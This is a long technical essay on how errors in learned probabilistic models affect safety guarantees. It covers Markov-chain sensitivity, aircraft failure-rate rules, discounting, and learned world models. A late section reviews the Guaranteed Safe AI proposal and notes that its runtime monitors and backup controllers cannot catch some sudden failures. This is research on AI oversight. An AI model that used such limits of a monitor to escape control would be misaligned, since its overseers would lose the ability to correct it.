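*Verifying the Long-Run Behavior of Probabilistic System Models* (Serrano Llerena, Böhme and colleagues, 2018) applies condition numbers to a model of how a company develops mobile apps. An app has a one-in-six chance of ever reaching customers. If it does, it moves forever between working, having a known bug and being under repair, and it works a fifth of the time. The long-run probability that an app is working is therefore 1/30. If the absolute errors in the uncertain transition probabilities add up to at most 0.001, this probability changes by at most about 0.00007 to first order.

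### Nearly separate modes and relative errors

A small absolute error can still be a large relative one. Ipsen and Meyer (1994), in *Uniform Stability of Markov Chains*, describe a chain in which an error of about 0.0001 raises a rare state's share of time 10,000-fold, from 10^-8 to 10^-4, which matters if that state is a failure. Yet the chain is well conditioned by every number in the table except 1/(1 − κ), which is uninformative here because the system almost always alternates between two common states.

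The slow server, by contrast, is badly conditioned for absolute errors but not for relative ones, because its ratio of overloaded to normal time is a/b. If a is 1% too high and b is 1% too low, the overloaded share rises from 0.5 to 0.505, no matter how slowly the server switches.

O'Cinneide proved in *Entrywise perturbation theory and error analysis for Markov chains* (1994) that this holds for stationary distributions generally. A version of the diagram formula from the gambler's ruin explains why. For a chain with L states, each diagram has L − 1 arrows, which lead from all the other states to the state whose share is being calculated. If every transition probability between different states changes by at most a factor of 1 + ρ, each state's share changes by at most a factor of (1 + ρ)^(2(L−1)).

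Thiede and colleagues give the exponent as L, which is too small for some chains with three or more states. Suppose three states lie in a line, and the system moves up with probability 0.001 and down with probability 0.5. The top state's share is almost proportional to the product of the two upward probabilities divided by the product of the two downward ones. If errors multiply both upward probabilities by 1.1 and divide both downward ones by 1.1, the share rises by 46%, close to 1.1^4 and more than the 33% that an exponent of 3 would allow.

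The same distinction applies when each mode contains many states. Standard theory treats nearly uncoupled chains as very sensitive, but Barlow shows in *Perturbation results for nearly uncoupled Markov chains with applications to iterative methods* that they are usually well conditioned if the errors respect their structure. *Blockwise Perturbation Theory for Markov Chains* (1998) reaches a similar conclusion for errors that are small relative to each block of the transition matrix. The probabilities of switching between modes form their own blocks, so their absolute errors must be far smaller than those in the probabilities within a mode.

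Ordinary data do not necessarily have this structure. By the calculation for rare failures, estimating a switching probability to within 10% takes about 384 observed switches. For the slow server, that means about 384 million steps in each mode. A log with a million steps in each mode contains on average one switch in each direction, which is too little to estimate the ratio of the two switching probabilities with any useful precision.

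### Which transitions have to be accurate

Thiede and colleagues give each transition its own sensitivity. Let Q_ij be the probability that a run from state i reaches state j before it returns to i. The error in the logarithm of any state's share is then at most

the sum over all transitions of |error in the probability of moving from i to j| / Q_ij.

Computing Q_ij from lower limits that hold for both chains makes this valid for large errors. The sensitivities 1/Q_ij are within a factor of two of the smallest possible. Computing all of them takes time that grows with the cube of the number of states, as does computing the stationary distribution.

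For example, suppose each of the slow server's modes contains two states, and the server moves between them with probability 0.5 at each step. The server can switch modes from only one state in each mode, with probability 10^-6. An error of 10^-6 in a transition within a mode changes every share by at most about 0.0002%, because the sensitivity is 2. The same error in a transition between modes can change a share by a third, because the sensitivity is a million.

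Thiede and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simplified problem from statistical physics. As the temperature falls, all eight traditional condition numbers grow exponentially, while many of the individual sensitivities stay bounded. Their bound also stays finite when one model lacks a direct transition from i to j, as long as runs can get from i to j by another route, whereas O'Cinneide's bound is infinite in that case.

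Solan and Vieille's condition from the gambler's ruin requires a small relative error only in the probabilities of frequent transitions. For the slow server, frequency is judged against that of a switch between modes, which happens about once in two million steps in each direction. If a transition is far rarer than that, its probability may be wrong by any factor. The condition also covers transitions that exist only in the learned model. Their frequency depends on how often the true system visits the state where they begin.

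With enough data, a chain learned by counting meets this condition with probability close to 1, because frequent transitions appear most often in the data. The guarantee is loose even for two states. If both switching probabilities are within 1%, it allows a 36% error in each mode's share, while the server's actual error is at most 1%.

Solan and Vieille also consider errors confined to one mode. If the states in that mode mix well, the learned chain can accurately estimate the share of the mode's time spent in each state, even if its estimate of how often the system leaves the mode is far off. The server's engineer might therefore know how an overloaded server behaves without knowing how much of the time it is overloaded.

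### Why mixing does not bound the chance of ever failing

If every state can reach every other, a run eventually visits every state with probability 1, as LibreTexts' *Mean First Passage Time for Ergodic Chains* explains. The unbounded reachability probability is therefore 1 in any such model, whatever the transition probabilities are. For example, a system that is repaired after each failure is certain to fail eventually, even if it is out of service only a millionth of the time.

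A safety claim about such a system needs a finite horizon. The usual method is to make the failed state absorbing and calculate the probability of entering it within H steps. *First Passage Value* (2014) models a walking robot's fall this way. But in the chain with the absorbing state, the effect of the starting state disappears only through failure, so the contraction bound becomes very large.

Suppose the fast server cannot fail in the normal mode and fails with probability 0.00002 per step in the overloaded mode. After a few steps, a server that is still running is overloaded about half the time, so its failure probability per step settles at a steady rate λ of about 0.00001. As in the two-state machine, the probability of failing within H steps is then about 1 − (1 − λ)^H, which is close to

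1 − e^(−λH).

An error in λ accumulates in the same way, but mixing reduces the effect of some errors. The table compares an error of 10^-6 in the probability of switching to the overloaded mode with an error of 10^-6 in that mode's failure probability.

| Horizon H | Failure probability | Effect of the switching error | Effect of the failure-probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.00000005 | 0.0005 |
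| 10,000 | 0.095 | 0.0000005 | 0.0045 |
| 100,000 | 0.632 | 0.0000018 | 0.018 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99995 | 0.000000002 | 0.000018 |

At 100,000 steps, the second error has about 10,000 times the effect of the first. A run that enters the overloaded mode because of the first error spends only about five extra steps there, with a one-in-10,000 chance of failing during them, whereas a run that enters the failed state because of the second error stays there permanently. An engineer who can take only a few more measurements should therefore use them to estimate the failure probability.

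The steady rate is accurate only if the system also mixes much faster than it fails. Once overloaded, the slow server fails after about 50,000 steps on average, long before it would return to normal. It therefore fails at a rate of about 0.00000095 per step, roughly the rate at which it becomes overloaded. The steady rate would again be 0.00001, because this server too would be overloaded half the time in the long run. If it starts in the normal mode, it fails within a million steps with probability 0.60, but a learned model that overestimates the probability of becoming overloaded by 10^-6 gives 0.83.

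### Estimating how fast a system mixes

An engineer who has a bound on δ can compute κ from the learned chain and use δ/(1 − κ) without estimating the true mixing time. The true κ differs from the learned one by at most 2δ. For a learned slow server with a one-step error of up to 10^-6, the true switching probabilities could both be zero, so the true server might stay in its first mode forever. The bound of 0.5 on the error in each mode's share covers this case.

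Bounding δ can itself require knowing the mixing time, because successive observations in one long log are not independent. For estimating the share of time a server is overloaded, a log of a billion steps is equivalent to about 111 million independent observations for the fast server, but only about 1,000 for the slow one.

Many statistical methods estimate mixing through the spectral gap. For a reversible chain, one that looks the same when run backwards, the gap is 1 minus the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix. *Quasi-optimal quantum Markov chain spectral gap estimation* (2026) defines the relaxation time as the inverse of this gap. The server's gap is a + b, so its relaxation time is 5 steps in the fast case and 500,000 in the slow one. Meyer (1994), in *Sensitivity of the Stationary Distribution of a Markov Chain*, calls it well known that a second eigenvalue close to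 1 makes a chain of moderate size badly conditioned.

Chains that are not reversible can have complex eigenvalues, and the spectral gap is then a less reliable guide to mixing. In *Estimating the Mixing Time of Ergodic Markov Chains*, Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019) instead estimate the pseudo-spectral gap, which is the largest gap per step found when comparing the chain with its time-reversed version over one step, two steps and so on. It bounds the mixing time from above and below. They estimate the transition probabilities from a single log and compute confidence intervals from the data alone.

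Karagulyan, Kasprzak and Alquier (2026), in *Minimax estimation of the pseudo-spectral gap of continuous Markov chains*, extend the approach to continuous states. They divide the space into cells, count the transitions between them, and refine the grid as the log grows. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error for n observations in d dimensions shrinks in proportion to

n^(−min(1/2, 2/(d + 2))),

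and they prove that no method can do better under their assumptions. Halving the error takes about four times as much data in one or two dimensions and 16 times as much in six. The estimator does not need to know how smooth the transition probabilities are or how soon the system can reach every region, but the size of its error depends on both. The confidence intervals that Karagulyan and colleagues derive from it are therefore not strict guarantees for a log of a given length.

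The mixing time is determined by the worst starting state, even if the system almost never visits it. *On the Impossibility of Estimating the Average Mixing Time* (2026) studies an alternative, the average mixing time, which reflects the dependence typically found along a single long log. It proves lower bounds on the data needed to estimate this average, which nearly match the amount known to be enough. The average can be misleading for a safety claim because it gives little weight to a rare mode from which the system recovers very slowly.

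None of these methods can detect a mode that is missing from both the data and the engineer's list of states. If the slow server starts in the normal mode, a log of 10,000 steps has a 99% chance of containing no switch. When the normal mode consists of many states that mix quickly among themselves, a chain learned from a log with no switch also mixes quickly, and its contraction bound is small.

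## Limiting the horizon in aircraft failure targets and by discounting

Over an unlimited horizon, an airplane with any constant positive rate of catastrophic failure is certain to have one, so regulators limit the rate rather than the probability of ever having one. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) require every catastrophic failure condition on a large airplane to be "extremely improbable". A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane.

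Only the guidance that accompanies the rules gives a number for this term. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) and EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24* (January 2020) both set the limit at an average probability on the order of 10^-9 per flight hour. EASA's *CS-25 Large Aeroplanes* lists four later amendments, the last from December 2023. According to EASA's *ED Decision 2023/021/R* (2023), that amendment's changes to the guidance concern development assurance and cross-references. The FAA wrote in 2024 that its probability terms match EASA's.

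### From one flight to a whole fleet

A rate per hour becomes a probability only once someone chooses a number of hours. At 10^-9 per hour, the probability of a given catastrophic failure on a ten-hour flight is 10^-8. A fleet of 1,000 airplanes that each fly about 3,300 hours a year for 30 years flies 10^8 hours in total. The probability of at least one such failure in that time is

1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095.

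Both regulators also define the term qualitatively, as a failure that nobody expects during the entire operational life of all airplanes of the type, so the horizon is the life of the fleet. The 10^-9 limit is consistent with this definition only for fleets that fly far less than a billion hours, because at a billion hours the probability of at least one such failure reaches 0.63. The FAA also accepts a calculated rate of up to three times the limit as "on the order of" 10^-9. At three times the limit, the probability over 10^8 hours is 0.26.

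The figure dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that a severe accident happened about once per million flight hours and that the airplane's systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. They therefore set a limit of 10^-7 per hour for all systems together. To avoid adding up every hazard, they later assumed that there were at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions, a number EASA describes as arbitrary, and gave each an equal share of the limit, 10^-9 per hour.

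If an airplane had 100 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, a fleet flying 10^8 hours would have ten catastrophic failures on average, although each condition would have a 90% chance of never occurring. The FAA says its figures are not accident-rate goals.

An hourly average can also understate a risk that exists only during part of a flight. Suppose a failure can happen only on landing, with probability 5 × 10^-9 per flight, and the average flight lasts five hours. Dividing by five would give 10^-9 per hour. For such failures, the FAA instead divides the probability per flight by one hour, which gives 5 × 10^-9 per hour and exceeds the tolerance of three times the limit.

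### What can show a rate of one in a billion

Testing alone cannot show such a low rate. By the earlier calculation for failure-free data, it takes about 3 billion flight hours without a failure to establish a rate of at most 10^-9 with 95% confidence. Ten test airplanes flying continuously would need about 34,000 years. Even the whole life of the fleet is too short, since 10^8 hours without a failure show only that the rate is below about 3 × 10^-8. If the true rate were ten times the limit, the fleet would still have a 37% chance of never having the failure.

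The evidence therefore has to come from the airplane's design. Suppose a function has two independent channels, both working at takeoff, and only the loss of both on the same flight is catastrophic. For a one-hour flight, each channel can have a failure probability of up to 3.2 × 10^-5, because the probability of losing both is then about 10^-9. About 95,000 failure-free hours per channel are enough to support that figure with 95% confidence.

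As with the nine components, this argument assumes that the two channels fail independently. A common cause that disables both at a rate of 10^-8 per hour would be ten times the limit, but would have only a 0.1% chance of appearing in 95,000 hours of data.

The regulators therefore don't rely on the calculation alone. They prohibit designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. Manufacturers also have to look for causes that could produce several failures at once, such as fire, leaking fluids, shared power supplies and maintenance errors. According to the FAA, a calculated 10^-9 is not enough if relevant experience indicates that the failure can occur.

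The FAA acknowledges that data on component failures are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates. For example, its list of accepted inputs gives the probability of a flight condition that requires a stall warning as 10^-2 per flight from in-service observation and 4 × 10^-6 from a Dutch research report. If the warning system has failed on one flight in 100,000, the probability that a one-hour flight needs the warning and lacks it is 10^-7 with the first value, which exceeds a limit of 10^-9, and 4 × 10^-11 with the second, which meets it.

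Under FAA guidance, a manufacturer that cannot validate critical data or assumptions can either add a safety margin to the analysis or the design, or show that the conclusion holds despite the uncertainty. The second option is a sensitivity analysis, which the bounds in the earlier sections make possible. For a Markov model, however, those bounds also require reliable transition probabilities and a correct support, and a model learned only from flight records has neither for failures this rare.

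### Shortening the horizon with inspections

Some failures stay hidden until another part also fails. Suppose a backup pump fails unnoticed at a rate of 10^-6 per hour, the main pump fails at the same rate, and the loss of both is catastrophic. If nobody checks the backup during a life of 100,000 hours, it is broken for about 5% of that time on average. So the main pump fails without a working backup at an average rate of about 4.8 × 10^-8 per hour, almost 50 times the limit.

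If the backup is checked every 1,000 hours and repaired if necessary, the probability that it is out of order returns to zero at each check. It is then out of order 0.05% of the time on average, and the combined rate falls to 5 × 10^-10. The check also makes the result less sensitive to an error in the failure rate. If the backup fails twice as often as estimated, the combined rate rises to 10^-9, and checking every 500 hours brings it back to 5 × 10^-10.

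Earlier US regulations did not prevent the certification of an airplane in which a hidden failure could combine with another to cause a catastrophe. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) addressed this with a rule that took effect that September, and EASA had adopted a similar one in 2020. If two failures together are catastrophic and one can stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show that further redundancy is impractical. The probability that the hidden failure is already present must be at most one in 1,000, and once it is present, the rate of the catastrophic failure must be on the order of 10^-5 per hour or less. The backup pump barely meets the first limit at the end of each 1,000-hour interval and easily meets the second.

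### Discounting as a random end to the mission

Many systems have no planned end, so their horizon cannot be set as a fixed number of hours. Discounting limits the horizon instead, because it is equivalent to ending the mission safely with probability 1 − γ before each step. With γ = 0.999, a mission without failures lasts 999 steps on average. About half of these missions end within 693 steps, and one in a hundred lasts more than 4,600.

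Let v be the probability that the machine fails before the mission ends. The mission must first continue, with probability γ. The machine then either fails, with probability p, or survives and faces the same situation again. So

v = γ(p + (1 − p)v),

which gives

v = γp / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

The denominator is the probability that a given step ends the run, either through a failure or because the mission is over. The numerator is the probability that the step ends the run through a failure. The discounted failure probability is therefore the fraction of runs that end in failure.

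At p = 0 the value is 0, and for small p it rises smoothly from there. Its derivative with respect to p is

γ(1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − p))²,

which equals γ/(1 − γ) at p = 0. This slope is the average number of steps in a mission, or 999 for γ = 0.999. The derivative only falls as p increases, so the discounted failure probability is never more than 999p. If the true p is one in a million and the learned model puts it at zero, the error is about 0.001, whereas the undiscounted answer would change from 1 to 0.

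### Two limits that give different answers

Discounting removes the jump at p = 0 only while γ stays fixed. The discounted failure probability depends almost entirely on the ratio of p to 1 − γ:

| Failure probability per step | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0098 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.50 |

The value approaches 0 down each column, where p approaches 0 at a fixed γ, and approaches 1 along each row, where γ approaches 1 at a fixed p. Along the diagonal, p and 1 − γ shrink together and the value stays at one half. If they shrink in a different fixed ratio, the value can approach any number between 0 and 1.

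An engineer therefore cannot recover the unlimited-horizon answer by computing discounted values for a learned model and letting γ approach 1. If the model has p = 0 but the true p is positive, all of these values are 0, while the correct limit is 1. The engineer has to choose γ based on how long the system will be in use, because γ cannot be estimated from the data.

When the failure rate is constant, a discount factor that matches the expected period of use gives a good approximation of the failure probability over that period. With a rate of 10^-9 per hour and use that ends at a random time, on average after 10^8 hours, the fleet's discounted failure probability is about 0.091, close to the 0.095 for exactly 10^8 hours.

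### A certain failure with a very low score

Discounting can be very misleading when failures come late. Compare a machine that always fails at step 5,000 with one that fails with probability 0.0001 at each step:

| Measure | Always fails at step 5,000 | Fails with probability 0.0001 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Failure within 1,000 steps | 0 | 0.095 |
| Failure within 10,000 steps | 1 | 0.63 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.999 | 0.007 | 0.09 |
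| Discounted, γ = 0.9999 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

With γ = 0.999, the first machine looks 13 times safer than the second, even though it is certain to fail within 10,000 steps and the second has a 37% chance of surviving them. A planner that minimises discounted failure would choose the first machine. It would also treat delaying a certain failure by 693 steps as equivalent to halving its probability.

The order of the two machines reverses at a γ of about 0.99975, which corresponds to an average mission of 4,000 steps. But a longer average mission does not remove the distortion. With γ = 0.9999, or an average mission of about 10,000 steps, a failure that is certain to happen at step 5,000 counts as a probability of only 0.61. One that is certain to happen at step 20,000 counts as 0.14, although a 10,000-step deadline would exclude it.

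A discounted value does give a valid upper bound for a fixed horizon. Every failure within H steps has a weight of at least γ^H, so

probability of failing within H steps ≤ v / γ^H.

For 10,000 steps and γ = 0.9999, this is about 2.7v, so a discounted failure probability of at most 0.0037 is enough to show that the machine fails with probability at most 1%. With γ = 0.999, the factor is about 22,000, and the discounted value would have to be below one in two million.

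Replacing parts on a schedule can prevent late failures. An engineer who replaces the first machine every 4,000 steps prevents its failure altogether. The FAA expects scheduled replacement where wear could contribute to a catastrophic failure, and it bases the calculated failure rates on the period before parts start to wear out. Replacement would not help the second machine, because its chance of failing on the next step is the same at any age.

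### Discounted temporal logic

Discounting also changes what it means for a system to satisfy a temporal-logic formula. If a run first fails at step k, "failure eventually occurs" has the value γ^k instead of true, and "failure never occurs" has the value 1 − γ^k. Averaging the first value over all runs of a machine with a constant failure probability gives the formula for v.

Luca de Alfaro, Thomas Henzinger and Rupak Majumdar developed a general theory of this kind in *Discounting the Future in Systems Theory* (2003). They argued that a possible bug in the distant future is less troubling than one today, and proved that small changes to a system cause only small changes in its discounted properties. In 2004, de Alfaro and colleagues introduced DCTL, a discounted version of CTL in which formulas have values between 0 and 1.

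They found that two ways of defining these values, which agree for CTL, can disagree for DCTL. Suppose a danger level is 0.5 now and will be either 0 or 1 at the next step, with equal probability, and γ is close to 1. Taking the highest discounted level on each run and averaging over runs gives about 0.75. Working backwards from the next step gives 0.5, because the current level of 0.5 is higher than the discounted average of the next level, which is just under 0.5. Anyone who states a requirement in DCTL therefore has to specify which definition applies.

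Later work applied discounting to LTL and to learning. Yang and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Littman and colleagues that showed one unlimited-horizon property was intractable to learn and argued for a discounted LTL. They list such changes to the objective among the ways around their own impossibility theorem, but leave open whether the resulting objectives are learnable. Alur and colleagues took up this question in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023). When all parts of a formula use the same discount factor, they translate it into a discounted sum of rewards, using an automaton to track the run's progress, so that standard learning algorithms can handle it.

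Discounting helps a learner in the two-button problem, where no fixed number of samples is otherwise enough for every exit probability. With γ = 0.999, about 20,700 samples are enough. If the exit probability is below about 0.00011, the correct button has a discounted success probability below 0.1, so a learner that accepts an error of 0.1 can press either button. For any higher exit probability, 20,700 samples keep the risk of choosing the wrong button below 5%.

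Discounting can also simplify the best policy. When there is a deadline, the best action may depend on how many steps remain. Under discounting, the mission ends at random and its expected remaining length is the same at every step, so a policy with one fixed action per state is enough to minimise the discounted probability of failure. Discounting suits a system that may be retired at any time for unrelated reasons, but not a flight with a planned landing.

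The disadvantage is that a learner may find the best policy for the wrong objective. Suppose a robot can take a slow route that always reaches the goal at step 1,000, or attempt a jump that reaches it at the first step with probability 0.5 and otherwise destroys the robot. With γ = 0.999, the slow route scores 0.37 and the jump 0.50, so the learner chooses the jump. The slow route scores higher only if γ is above about 0.9993. If the slow route took a million steps, γ would have to be above 0.9999993.

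Some learning methods try to avoid this by using objectives that become exactly LTL in the limit, but Yang and colleagues call that limit unreachable. The learner does not know the transition probabilities that determine how close to the limit it must get. A higher γ also requires more data. In the two-button problem, raising γ from 0.999 to 0.999999 increases the number of samples needed from about 20,700 to 20.7 million.

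## Neural world models as the object of verification

For catastrophic failures, aircraft regulators want evidence about the design as well as a calculated rate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar standard for powerful AI systems. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or gives an upper bound on the probability that it does not. The specification can be a PCTL formula or a set of limits on reachability probabilities, so errors in the world model can affect the verifier's result in the ways described so far.

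### What the proposal assumes about error and time

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. Trained black-box simulators rank lowest. Causal models that human experts have fully audited and models formally verified against the laws of physics rank higher. They expect that hand-written models may be impossible for environments as complex as human users or the world economy, and that developers will have to use machine learning for these.

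They discuss the time horizon in a footnote. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step over n steps, and a policy provably meets the specification in the model. The policy then meets it in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

This is the bound from the two-state machine, so with ε = 0.0001 it guarantees only a 0.37 probability of staying safe for 10,000 steps.

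They also suggest deploying the system for a limited time and shutting it down unless it passes verification again. This makes each proof easier, but the risk still accumulates. If each deployment lasts 100 steps and ε stays at 0.0001, the guarantee for 100 deployments in a row is again only 0.37. Repeated verification raises this guarantee only if new observations make the model more accurate or correct its estimate of the current state.

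Another suggestion is a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a backup system if they disagree. A monitor can catch a gradual drift, but if the model lacks a transition that leads straight to an irreversible failure, the monitor can't detect the error until the failure has happened.

### Critics and replies

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that developers will at best get guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour, and only "over short periods of time". He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers formally verified that its software would not fail from internal bugs. By one analysis,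 software accounts for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so a perfect proof would leave about 80% of the risk. Dickson adds that a physical model also needs detailed data about the starting state, which are often harder to get than the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This last argument is weaker, because an agent can succeed with a poor long-range model by observing the result of each step and correcting course. But a verifier has to predict the whole run in advance, including rare failures the agent may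 never need to consider.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model can be safe to use without being exact, as long as it allows for everything the real system can do. For example, a model can correctly state that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its value. The ranges in an interval MDP work the same way, but the resulting bound can be valid and still too wide to be useful.

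The same reply calls it an open question how long a horizon a policy can be verified over, and suggests a way to keep horizons short. The verifier checks only that a simpler backup controller could still return the system to safety, which may require looking just two steps ahead. The long-horizon problem then shifts to the backup controller, which must be shown to be safe for as long as it may have to run. If each short check also has a small probability of being wrong, those probabilities add up over the mission.

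### Where the programme stands in 2026

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to be the largest test of the proposal. It originally aimed to show that AI could control safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so to build support for deploying powerful AI only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme had dropped plans to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the new programme thesis of May 2026, moves the £18 million for that work to mathematical tools. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than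 before. The first applications are now in cybersecurity, and the programme ends in late 2027.

Work on uncertain world models continues. Ammann still wants a modelling language combining probabilities with uncertainty that has no known probability. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active work on certifying AI agents and verifying stochastic models, although several other theory projects have closed.

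Cybersecurity is an easier place to start because the proof is about the program code itself. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. This shows that AI can do much of the work of verification, but faster verification does not make a learned world model more accurate.

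### A small positive probability for every next state

Many neural networks that predict one of a fixed list of outcomes end in a softmax layer. The network gives each possible next state j a score z_j, and the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p_j = e^(z_j) / (sum of e^(z_k) over all next states k).

An exponential is never zero, so every listed state gets a positive probability. Suppose there are only two states, "working" and an absorbing "failed", and the score for "failed" is always 20 below the score for "working". The model's failure probability is then about 2 × 10^-9 per step. The probability of failing is 0.002 within a million steps, 0.87 within a billion, and 1 over an unlimited horizon.

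The verified probability of staying safe forever is therefore 0, even if the real machine cannot fail. The same holds for larger models if the scores stay within fixed limits and no other state is absorbing. Luo and colleagues describe networks that output a normal distribution for the next state as a common choice. These networks have the same problem because a normal distribution gives every region some probability.

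Training raises the probability a network gives to the next states in the data, so on data without failures it keeps lowering the failure score. The small failure probability that remains is not evidence of a real risk. Longer training on the same 1,000 failure-free steps might widen the gap in scores from 10 to 20 and lower the learned failure probability from 0.000045 to 2 × 10^-9. The data would still only support an upper limit of about 0.003 on the failure probability, with 95% confidence.

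Setting small outputs to zero causes the opposite error. Suppose the true and learned failure probabilities are both 10^-7 per step, and the modeller sets every probability below 10^-6 to zero. The real machine fails within ten million steps with probability 0.63, but the edited model never fails. Removing many small outputs can also cause a large one-step error. If 50,000 next states each have a probability just below 10^-6, removing them discards almost 5% of the total probability.

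Computer arithmetic can round a small transition probability to zero without anyone choosing to. In the standard 16-bit half-precision format, the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10^-8, so a probability of 2 × 10^-9 becomes zero. The same network would then be unable to fail in 16-bit arithmetic, even though it would be certain to fail eventually in 32-bit arithmetic. Hatfield-Dodds warns that a proof can be irrelevant to the network that runs if it treats the network's floating-point numbers as real numbers.

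A model that represented the uncertainty more accurately would give the per-step failure probability the unstable interval from 0 to 0.003. This leaves the probability of ever failing undetermined but limits the probability of failing within ten steps to about 3%.

### Small average errors on the wrong states

Training a network reduces its average error on the data, but the bounds depend on its error in the states that the policy visits. Jiang explains that we can convert the first error into the second if no state is much more common under the policy than in the data. The conversion multiplies the average error by the largest ratio of a state's frequency under the policy to its frequency in the data.

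For example, suppose a robot's data come from a careful human driver who spends 0.1% of the time near a ledge. The model has a one-step error of 0.5 near the ledge and none elsewhere, so its average error on the data is 0.0005. With that average, the linear bound on the error in the ten-step probability of falling is only 0.005. But if the new policy spends 20% of its time near the ledge, the model's average one-step error under that policy is 0.1, which is 200 times as large, and the bound rises to 1. If the data contain no visits to the ledge, the ratio is infinite.

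Planning with the model makes this worse because, as in the drone test, a planner tends to prefer actions whose estimates are too optimistic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this model exploitation. A good score on held-out data from the human driver cannot rule it out.

Luo and colleagues give a version of the simulation lemma that uses the average error and adds a term for how far the new policy differs from the one that collected the data. The added term is often too large for the bound to be useful. For example, suppose γ = 0.99, rewards are at most 1 per step, and the new policy's KL divergence from the data-collecting policy is at most 0.0001 in every state. Even with a perfect model, the bound on the error in total reward is then 283, although the largest possible total is 100.

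Many networks predict a single next state instead of a distribution, and for these the total variation distance does not reflect the size of the error. If a robot moves to 1.000 metres and the network predicts 1.001 metres, the two outcomes do not overlap, so the one-step error δ is 1. A prediction that is wrong by ten metres also has a δ of 1. Jiang therefore argues that the usual training method, which reduces the squared distance between the predicted and actual states, does not control the error used in the standard bounds.

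### How errors in a predicted position grow

A more suitable measure is how far the predicted state is from the true one. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, use the Wasserstein distance, here in the version that takes the average distance that probability has to move. They assume a one-step error of at most Δ for every state and action. They also use a Lipschitz factor K, the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two starting points. For any fixed sequence of actions, the error after n steps is then at most

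Δ(1 + K + K² + ⋯ + K^(n−1)).

The argument is the same as for mixing, with K in place of the contraction coefficient κ. Unlike κ, K can exceed 1. The proof works with the K of either the true system or the model, so the bound can use the smaller one. Asadi and colleagues show that the bound is tight for deterministic linear models.

With a one-step error of 1 millimetre, the bound is:

| Steps | K = 0.9 | K = 1 | K = 1.1 |
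|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 mm | 10 mm | 16 mm |
| 50 | 9.9 mm | 50 mm | 1.16 m |
| 100 | 10 mm | 100 mm | 138 m |

When K is 0.9 and the one-step error is 1 millimetre, the accumulated error never exceeds 10 millimetres. When K is 1.1 and the robot must stay within 10 centimetres of its predicted path, the bound allows 25 steps with the same one-step error. Training the model more accurately, to a one-step error of 0.1 millimetres, extends this to only 48 steps. With K = 1, the same improvement would extend the horizon from 100 steps to 1,000.

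Using a single K for the whole system can make the bound very pessimistic. Asadi and colleagues describe a small grid in which two neighbouring positions can end up two cells apart because a wall blocks one of the moves. K is therefore 2, and the bound doubles at every step, although most moves leave the distance unchanged.

Verification also requires converting an error in position into an error in the probability of failure. Jiang notes that this is easy when the predicted outcome changes smoothly with the state, but whether a car collides can change abruptly. Shifting the car by a millimetre may determine whether it hits a wall. A deterministic model can still support a safety claim if its predicted path stays farther from every obstacle than the largest possible position error.

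For a random system, the Wasserstein distance bounds only the average error. If the distance is 1 millimetre at some step and the predicted path stays at least 10 centimetres from every obstacle, the probability of a collision at that step is at most 1%. These bounds add up over successive steps, and lowering the bound for one step to one in a million would require a distance of 0.0001 millimetres.

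As one remedy, *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) applies layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network, so that the predicted state moves away from its starting point by at most a fixed distance per step. The total distance then grows at most linearly with the number of steps, rather than exponentially. But the limit depends on the network's weights, not its accuracy, so reducing the one-step error does not tighten it.

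### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Tests of learned world models show both kinds of growth. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared several models on simulated physical tasks. One of them, MoSim, predicts each state only from the previous one. Its error was relatively low at first but grew exponentially with the length of the rollout, in which the model runs on its own predictions. The errors of the other three models grew less. On a task with a spinning object, errors eventually fell, probably because the object came to rest. In the terms of Asadi and colleagues, K is below 1 when different starting points lead to the same resting state.

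Video models tend to lose detail gradually. In *Nano World Models* (2026), a model trained on a shooting game received four true frames and generated the next 46 one at a time. The general layout and camera motion stayed correct, but errors built up in details such as how weapons looked. Using more computation on each frame lowered the error throughout the rollout.

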